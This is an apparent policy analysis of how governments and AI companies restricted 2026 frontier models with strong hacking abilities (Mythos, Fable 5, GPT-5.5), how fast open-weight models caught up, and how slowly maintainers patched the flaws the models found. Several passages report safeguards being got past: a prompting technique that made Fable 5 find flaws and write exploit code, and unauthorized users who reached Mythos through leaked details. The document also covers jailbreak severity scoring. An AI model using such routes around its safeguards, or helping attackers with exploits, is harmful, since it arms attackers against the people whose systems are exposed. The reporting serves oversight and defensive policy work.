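Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said the government had cleared Mythos 5 for a limited group. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, also from DeepLearning.AI, put the group at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline until the government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and returned worldwide the next day. For those few days, approved organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while the public couldn't use the safer Fable 5. This follows the logic of differential access, although it looks backwards, because the government could check roughly 100 organisations but not the public.

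Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days. GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after its preview began. Mythos 5 took longer. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for the rest of Glasswing, including partners abroad.

When the controls ended, Anthropic also promised closer cooperation. It will give government testers earlier access to models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with them, provide computing power, and notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. These promises may well improve the testing, and they also show how much a government can obtain without a licensing law.

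### The framework that stayed secret

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary process in detail. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that they had met the deadline but would not disclose what they had designed. Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed at a White House meeting with AI companies on 4 August.

According to those sources, a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. Axios reported that the framework doesn't clearly define the last two criteria. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access. If this applies to the developer's own staff, the review would be a rare outside limit on how a company uses a model before release. Various officials would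 carry out the review, with no single agency in charge. The sources could not say who would count as a trusted partner, or whether foreign governments might qualify.

The framework excludes open models, and it reportedly adds that nothing in it should restrict them after release. This is odd if the aim is to catch dangerous models in time, because review before release matters most for open weights, which nobody can withdraw afterward. The exclusion also covers the Chinese models that worry officials most.

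There are practical reasons to exclude open models from the review. A voluntary US process has no power over a company in Beijing, and reviewing only American open models would put them at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. Developers of open models disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. It spares them the review, but some told Nolan that customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could volunteer.

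### An accord without penalties

On 29 September Trump signed a further voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that at the launch the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But the White House was also considering making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

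The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Companies face no penalties for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

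These commitments cover how a company checks itself, not who may use its models. They could still affect access indirectly. If an auditor finds that a company's account checks are weak, the company's board has a reason to delay a release, though the accord lets the company go ahead.

### What the law requires

The main laws on frontier AI in California, New York and the European Union mostly require testing, disclosure and reporting. None of them requires a company to release a model in stages or give defenders early access.

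California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce serious risks. They must also report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office and protect employees who raise safety concerns. AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models* compares these duties to the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach.

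The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, giving the European Commission power to restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. It also requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce serious risks. The Commission could use its power to delay or narrow a release, but the law doesn't make restricted access the normal first stage.

The US measures differ in whether they bind a company and whether they control access.

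| Measure | Main content | Controls who gets access? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Government tests before and after release | No | No |
| Order 14409 and the August framework | Up to 30 days of government access, then a joint choice of partners | Yes, for early access | No |
| June export controls | A ban on use by foreign nationals | Yes, by nationality | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 preview | Government feedback on a list of customers | Yes, customer by customer | No |
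| September accord | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Published risk framework and incident reports | No | Yes |

The export control was the only binding measure that dealt with access, and it was designed for another purpose. It could separate users by nationality, but not by whether they defend hospitals or plan to attack them.

### Amodei's plan for a statute

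Dario Amodei proposed a more systematic approach in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants legislation that would require frontier companies to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

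Amodei's plan would apply much earlier than a release review does, so its rules could cover a model during internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But power over training is greater than power over release, because a government that blocks a training run can prevent a model from existing. Power over training would therefore need even clearer limits than the ones Anthropic asked for in June.

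Another proposal in Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would put frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsored it, objects to leaving frontier AI to national security agencies, whose work the public can't see or question.

### Secret rules and arbitrary decisions

Trahan also complained in June that officials were deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, without a law or a process. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who once advised the Trump administration, thinks the country has had an informal licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Under an ordinary licensing law, applicants would at least know what they had to prove and where to appeal. The 20 customers who got GPT-5.6 were chosen without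 published criteria, and those who didn't get it had no way to challenge the decision.

People who agree on little else made the same complaint about secrecy. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argued that a secret evaluation defeats its own purpose. People want tests so that someone other than the developer can tell them whether a model is safe, and they can't learn that from a hidden test. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations rejected "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

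On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, and more than two dozen other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. The others included the progressive group Public Citizen and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity. A day later, the White House had still not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

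Some secrecy is probably necessary. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* noted that a detailed benchmark for attacks could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems. Developers could also train a model to do well, or badly, on tests they had seen. Both are reasons to classify the test questions, but they don't explain why the definition of a covered model should be secret. Londoño accepts that the government should withhold details useful to attackers and publish the rest. On 3 August, five Democratic senators similarly asked for an unclassified explanation, with a classified annex if necessary, of who makes the decisions and how a developer can appeal.

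### Favouritism and capture

Secret criteria also make it hard to show that a decision was fair. Londoño warned that people would suspect cronyism whether the government approved a model or blocked it. In March the White House banned Claude from military use after Anthropic tried to rule out surveillance and autonomous weapons. When the government took Anthropic's newest models off the market in June, it had no published standard to show that the earlier quarrel played no part. A written rule would have protected both the government and the company. Nobody has shown that the quarrel influenced the decision, and the quick settlement suggests that security was at least part of the reason.

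A different worry is regulatory capture. According to Campus Technology, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft of the August framework and sent joint comments. They reportedly won the right to keep running comparison tests during development without government interference. Smaller developers have fewer security staff and fewer contacts in Washington, and they know less about what the framework contains. According to the September letter, sharing the framework only with the biggest companies could entrench their models. Axios reported in December that Sacks had also called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

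The charge of regulatory capture has some basis, but the framework seems to cover only the most advanced closed models, so the leading companies carry most of the burden and many smaller ones carry none. Strict rules for everyone would favour large companies more, because the cost of compliance is a smaller share of their income. The danger of capture grows if customers start to look for government approval, or if membership of the trusted group brings a long commercial lead. Congress could reduce both risks by publicly setting a capability threshold and letting any developer above it use the same process.

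### What a month costs

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology put the objection about delay most bluntly: "This is how you crash the U.S. AI market." Axios, which quoted him in June, added that US laboratories could face delays that Chinese rivals do not, and cited two evaluations in which Chinese systems already matched the best US models on cybersecurity. The five senators feared that unpredictable restrictions would push businesses and foreign governments towards Chinese models that seem easier to get.

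A government review can use up part of the head start it is meant to protect for defenders. Suppose a rival will publish a comparable model four months after a US company finishes its own. Defenders have four months to make repairs if they get the US model immediately, but only three if the government keeps it to itself for the first 30 days. The review is worth the delay only if officials use that month to fix important flaws, or if it stops a release that would have helped attackers sooner.

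Supporters can reply that 30 days is a maximum, and that companies often delay releases on their own. OpenAI spent several extra weeks on Astra to strengthen its safeguards. If government testers worked during those weeks, they would add little delay. However, officials reportedly asked companies in August to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing models that late is more realistic, but it leaves less company work to overlap with the review. Giving a few trusted partners access during the review would delay defenders less, though the order as written makes those partners wait until the government has finished.

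## How long the head start lasts and whether the limits hold

Project Glasswing's members got Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Attackers could catch up by using a rival's model or published weights, or if the restriction fails. How soon they do depends on which capability they need, because models could find software flaws well before they could reliably write exploits or take over a whole network.

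### A rival within weeks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to take it over completely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps, and no earlier model had finished the whole path.

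OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the end of April, at most 23 days after Glasswing began, and it did almost as well as Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* reports that it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. On 7 May, 30 days after Glasswing began, OpenAI opened GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders. The public could already use the ordinary GPT-5.5 with its safeguards on.

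The gap looked wider after AISI tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. But ten attempts is a small sample. If both models had a true success rate of 45% on The Last Ones, each would have about a one in four chance of succeeding 3 times or fewer, and about the same chance of succeeding 6 times or more.

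Larger tests show more clearly where the models differ. CAISI, the US government's testing unit, used ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of the software and the patch, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. It earns points for each of 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. But GPT-5.5 did slightly better on a set of 285 hard hacking puzzles, scoring 70.5% to Mythos Preview's 65.6%.

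Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-writing. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. So although GPT-5.5 followed within weeks, it was about four months of ordinary progress behind. The margins of error are wide, at 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5. According to Epoch, many people thought the two models were equal because some early comparisons used the weaker checkpoint of Mythos Preview and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

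Epoch was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws. Glasswing members reported far more flaws after April, but they were also spending far more on the search. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI scanners on their code before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thought Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and a better sense of which flaws were serious.

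Anthropic ended part of the head start on 9 June, 63 days after Glasswing began, when it put the Mythos-class Fable 5 on general release. By August, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones. Attackers could sign up for these models but had to get past their safeguards to use them for attacks, an obstacle that open-weight models remove.

### How to measure the lag of open-weight models

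The usual way to measure the head start is to give an open-weight model the same tests as older closed models, find the closed model with the most similar score, and count the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applied this method in July to GLM-5.2, the Z.ai model that Hugging Face used to analyse its break-in. On short tasks that each test one skill, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025.

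Evaluators often want to combine many tests, and not every model has taken all of them. CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. In its simplest form, if a model with ability A has probability p of solving a task with difficulty D, then:

p / (1 − p) = 10^((A − D) / 400)

The left side is the odds of success. Gaining 400 points of ability multiplies the odds by ten, so a model that solved half the tasks at a given difficulty would then solve 10 in 11, or 91%. The evaluator plots the ability of the best closed models over time and finds when they reached the open model's level.

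Epoch AI uses a general index of this kind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies a cyber version of it to Z.ai's later GLM-5.3. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model.

| Open-weight model | Measured by | Tests | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best available since January 2026 | Epoch AI | General index | 4 months on average |
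| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Cyber, software, science, mathematics and reasoning | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Cyber index | 6–7 months |

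Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. A long network attack requires a model to plan and recover from mistakes over many hours, and open-weight models have been weaker at this than at short puzzles. Results also depend on who runs the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro reportedly did worse in CAISI's private tests than DeepSeek's own report suggested. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

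Evaluators also have to choose which dates to compare. A company may offer a model as a hosted service weeks before it publishes the weights, and only the weights give attackers a copy that nobody monitors. The developer of the best closed model may also have used it privately for months before releasing it.

The same lag in months means a bigger difference in ability when the frontier is moving faster. AISI tracks the length of cyber task that a frontier model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can handle tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

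All these estimates describe the past. GLM-5.2 matched a model from February, but that did not show how long open-weight developers would need to match the much larger advance in April. AISI warned in July that its figures did not predict this, which would depend on the models that came next.

### Open-weight models catch up with Mythos

GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, 70 days after Glasswing began. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep had found it level with leading US models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. In CAISI's exploit tests, however, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, well under half of Mythos Preview's score. Both findings can be true because the companies mostly tested the skill that had already spread.

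Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The UK and US governments' AI institutes tested it together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model did not produce an exploit that could run arbitrary code in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest US models did so in 20 on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, but it completed the whole attack in one of 10 attempts. Less than four months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish that test, an open-weight developer had a model that could occasionally finish it.

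Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company was delaying the release of the weights by two weeks because of the model's ability to find and exploit flaws. The planned release date was therefore about 28 August, 143 days after Glasswing began.

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. Developers' own scores deserve some suspicion, but Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 on the same test, 24.4% and 32.2%, almost exactly match those from the two governments. Z.ai also reported that GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws on CyberGym. This is weak evidence that the two models are equally capable, because the top models all score about 84% on CyberGym and Epoch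 suspects that the test can no longer distinguish them. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, far ahead of GLM-5.3.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), who writes about open models, revisits his earlier claim that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of April's Mythos by all measures. He had pointed out that little seemed to have changed more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, and concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. At the end of October, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, he largely stood by that conclusion but was nervous about it. Security teams at Glasswing's members and elsewhere had also had the months since April to prepare, so the quiet start to September doesn't show what an April leak would have done.

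Barry's estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind conflicts with Lambert's claim, because it would mean GLM-5.3 matched closed models from about January or February, before Mythos Preview. ExploitBench covers one kind of exploit in one program, while Barry's index covers many tests, so GLM-5.3 had probably caught up at writing exploits but not on the wider range of tests.

The clearest match came later, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called it the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level on AISI's new simulated networks, which have stronger security than its earlier ones. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in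 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but never finished.

The model refused none of the tasks, so AISI didn't need a jailbreak. Each successful attack cost about $42. The price matters because an attacker who can afford hundreds of attempts doesn't need a model that succeeds every time.

The simulated networks still had no human defenders, so AISI would not conclude that either model could break into a well-defended organisation. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both did, so approved users of the newest closed models still have an advantage.

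### An uninvited group

The restriction on Mythos Preview reportedly failed on the day of the announcement, when a handful of people in a private online forum got access, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that one of them was a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed where to find the model from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from the AI training start-up Mercor.

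The group reportedly used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign that the activity went beyond its outside vendors' systems or affected its own, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*.

Defenders had no head start over these few people. The group apparently used the model where it was already running rather than copying the weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. But the case exposes a weakness in approving organisations one at a time, because each has employees and suppliers, as does the developer. If the group had been criminals, they could have spent those two weeks collecting exploits.

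### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation. Researchers at Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 "may be an illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not answer Axios' request for comment.

If the suggestion is right, the distilled answers came from two models that anyone could use, not from the restricted Mythos Preview. Distillation requires a large number of a model's answers, and a developer trying to copy the model is less likely to get them through a few dozen approved organisations than through millions of anonymous accounts. Restricting a model may therefore slow those trying to copy it as well as those who would use it for cyberattacks, and general release may shorten the head start even when the safeguards against cyberattacks work.

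The Decoder suggested that distillation might also explain why Kimi K3 did so badly on exploits. This would make sense if the models it learned from had refused to write exploits, because their answers would then have contained little to copy. But Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 a few months later, so any such protection did not last long.

### What Amazon's researchers found

In June, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, though its safeguards should have prevented it from doing so. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The researchers' report led to the export controls that took the model offline.

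Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's older Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work and to none of the abilities that distinguish Mythos. It still trained the classifier that now blocks the technique almost every time. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

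The re-tests support the restriction in one way, because Amazon's researchers did not get past the safety margin, and what they obtained within it was no better than what an attacker could already have. Defenders therefore kept their full head start on the more dangerous skills.

If Kimi K2.7 can find these flaws, blocking Fable 5 from finding them does little to stop attackers, who can use another model. The block does hinder defenders who rely on Fable 5. Defenders had no head start to protect on flaws this easy to find.

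Both conclusions are limited. Anthropic ran the re-tests while trying to get its product back online, and tested only the flaws in one report. Fable 5 may be able to find other flaws that weaker models can't. Confirming a flaw that someone has already pointed out is also easier than finding it in a large program, so a re-test can make weak models look more useful to attackers than they are.

### A scale for jailbreaks

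Anthropic's June proposal for the common severity scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing members, scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker models. A jailbreak that greatly speeds up even an expert scores high.
- **Breadth** is the number of different offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
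- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack. A technique that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
- **Discoverability** is how easily someone else could get hold of the technique. One that is already online scores high.

Amazon's technique would score low on capability gain if Anthropic's re-tests are right. Anthropic did not publish a full score for it or explain how to combine the four numbers. Averaging them could make a jailbreak that is very powerful but hard to discover look moderate. For the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids, Anthropic promised to start countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

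Capability gain also changes over time. A jailbreak that unlocked Mythos-level exploits in June would have scored high, but it would score lower in December because people can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro. This makes sense for deciding how urgently to fix one jailbreak. But scores could fall while attackers' abilities rise, which could mislead developers and governments if they use the scale to judge overall danger.

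### From one month to eight

| Model | Available to | Date in 2026 | Days after 7 April | Compared with the Mythos models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Public, with safeguards | By 7 May | At most 30 | Close on puzzles and networks, behind on exploits |
| Fable 5 | Public, with safeguards | 9 June | 63 | Same underlying model as Mythos 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone with the hardware | 16 June | 70 | Well behind |
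| Kimi K3 | Anyone with the hardware | 27 July (planned) | 111 | Behind, but completed The Last Ones once |
| GLM-5.3 | Anyone with the hardware | About 28 August | 143 | Close to Mythos Preview on exploits |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone with the hardware | November | 208–237 | Level with Mythos 5 on simulated networks |

An attacker who needs a private copy probably has to wait about five or six months. GLM-5.3 followed Mythos Preview by 143 days and nearly matched it on exploits. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on networks, and its weights came out 145 to 174 days after Mythos 5's release in June. If the same interval applied to GPT-6 Astra, which approved defenders received on 3 September, an open-weight equivalent would appear between late January and late February 2027. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier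 during 2027.

The estimated head start for Mythos Preview ranges from about one month to eight months. The one-month figure assumes that attackers could make do with GPT-5.5, despite its weaker exploits, and could get past its safeguards. That is plausible for a skilled group, given that even the later GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse many jailbreak attempts in OpenAI's own tests.

The eight-month figure is right only if the safeguards on every hosted model held, nobody used stolen access for attacks, and attackers had no use for an open-weight model until it could match Mythos 5 at taking over a network. The last assumption is the weakest, because many attackers need only one working exploit, which they could probably get from GLM-5.3 by the end of August.

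## Whether defenders repair their systems in time

A head start of one to eight months is useful only if defenders use it to repair their systems. Anthropic published its first results from Project Glasswing on 22 May 2026, 45 days after the scheme began. By then, according to Anthropic, progress in software security was limited by how fast people could verify, report and patch flaws, and no longer by how fast they could find them.

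### What members found in the first weeks

The roughly 50 members had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software, an average of about 200 each. Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its staff thought the model had a lower false-alarm rate than human testers.

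Mozilla has the clearest record of repairs. It fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reported that 180 were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It also reported that Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had helped find 22 flaws for Firefox 148 in February. Some of the increase from 22 to 271 may come from a bigger search rather than a better model.

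Most projects could not have kept up with that many reports. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reported that Mozilla pulled in several engineering teams to handle even the smaller batch in February and treated the work like a security incident. Firefox also updates itself on most computers, so Mozilla's fixes reach users quickly.

Outsiders can check very little of the members' work. Members counted the flaws they found themselves, and Anthropic held back the details until patches were widely installed. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the members had repaired. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to take its word. There was also no control group, such as similar companies searching equally hard with a model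 anyone could use.

Software makers' patch counts give some indirect evidence that defenders are repairing more flaws, though nobody knows how many are left. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release, and Microsoft expected its monthly patch count to keep growing for some time.

### From suspected flaw to patch

Anthropic published much more about open-source software, which it scanned itself. Over several months, it ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 projects and found 23,019 suspected flaws. Outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic's own staff, then tried to reproduce the flaws the model had rated as serious, reassessed their severity, and wrote reports for the people who maintain each project.

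| Stage, as of 22 May | Flaws | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 6,202 | 26.9% of all suspected flaws |
| People checked | 1,752 | 28.2% of the 6,202 |
| Real | 1,587 | 90.6% of those checked |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% of those checked |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 8.5% of the 6,202 |
| Patched | 75 | 14.2% of those reported |

Nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, but the model often rated their severity too high. If the same rates hold for the unchecked flaws, about 3,900 of the 6,202 it flagged are serious. Only 75 of the 6,202, or 1.2%, had a patch.

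Some of the 530 reported flaws are not among the 1,094 confirmed ones, because some maintainers had asked for reports without waiting for a human check. Anthropic relied on the model's own severity rating for those flaws.

Anthropic expected the number of patches to rise because most of the 90 days that software makers conventionally get to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it still remained. It also probably missed a few existing patches, since some projects release fixes without an advisory and Anthropic had to search for them. But it admitted that it was adding work to an already overloaded system. Maintainers had been dealing with a flood of poor bug reports written by AI, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

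Slow volunteers explain only part of the low total. Anthropic had not yet reported 827 serious flaws it had confirmed, while maintainers still had 455 reported flaws to patch.

### The count in November

Anthropic (2026) tracks the open-source work on a public dashboard, last updated on 2 November. The dashboard covers flaws of every severity, so its totals cannot be compared with the 75 patches for 530 serious flaws. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the corresponding totals for May.

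| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of reported flaws without a patch has tripled, even though the share with a patch has doubled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month on average, and maintainers patched about 100. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the flaws already reported, even if Anthropic sent no more. The true backlog is smaller because some reports are false alarms or describe bugs that maintainers have decided not to fix.

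Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, draws a harsher conclusion. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 suspected flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, traces the difference between VulnCheck's count and the dashboard's to their methods. Garrity counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, its list of individual flaws, while the dashboard counts every reported flaw for which a project has since released a patch.

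The dashboard's count is the better measure of repairs, and by that count, repairs have continued steadily. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported in September that the dashboard listed 421 patches. Another 208 were added over roughly the next two months, about the same pace as during the summer. However, repairs have not sped up to match the search for vulnerabilities.

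Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic itself had listed twice. Garrity also took a jump in duplicates, from 2 to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, which this definition doesn't support. The 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence for his worry.

Anthropic's 94.2% accuracy rate applies only to the 6,376 flaws that outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total, and it includes bugs that are real but that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. In September, Garrity compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. A project that sorts its queue by Claude's ratings will spend much of its time on flaws that can wait.

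### Too few people to check and fix

In October, Anthropic tried to get around the shortage of reviewers by letting open-source projects sign up to receive reports of suspected flaws without waiting for review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that the company had reviewed about 6,000 of 29,000 suspected flaws in six months. Projects in the service get reports faster, but their maintainers have to do the checking. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* therefore recommends the service only to projects that can already keep up with verified reports. By November, almost two-thirds of all the flaws Anthropic had reported had gone out directly, without an outside firm's check.

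Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by early November, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were still undecided. People have audited curl for years, so it probably has fewer real flaws left than most software, but someone still had to read all 34 reports. According to KIberblick, curl has accepted less serious security reports only as public issues since 26 October because there are so many.

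Checking a report takes judgement as well as time. *The next circle of security hell* (Michał Górny, 2026) describes the work from the point of view of someone who packages software for Linux users. Maintainers have to decide how important a flaw is, which depends on how people use the program. They also have to decide whether a proposed fix is correct or will break something else. Górny fears that people who hurry to patch everything may be making things worse.

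Most widely used open-source projects have few people to make repairs. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94% of such projects, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year. OpenAI's open-source scheme pays experts from the security firm Trail of Bits to help. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* explains that they check every report by hand before a maintainer sees it, because the models still produce many false positives. In the first five days, the scheme found hundreds of issues to review, and maintainers accepted dozens of patches.

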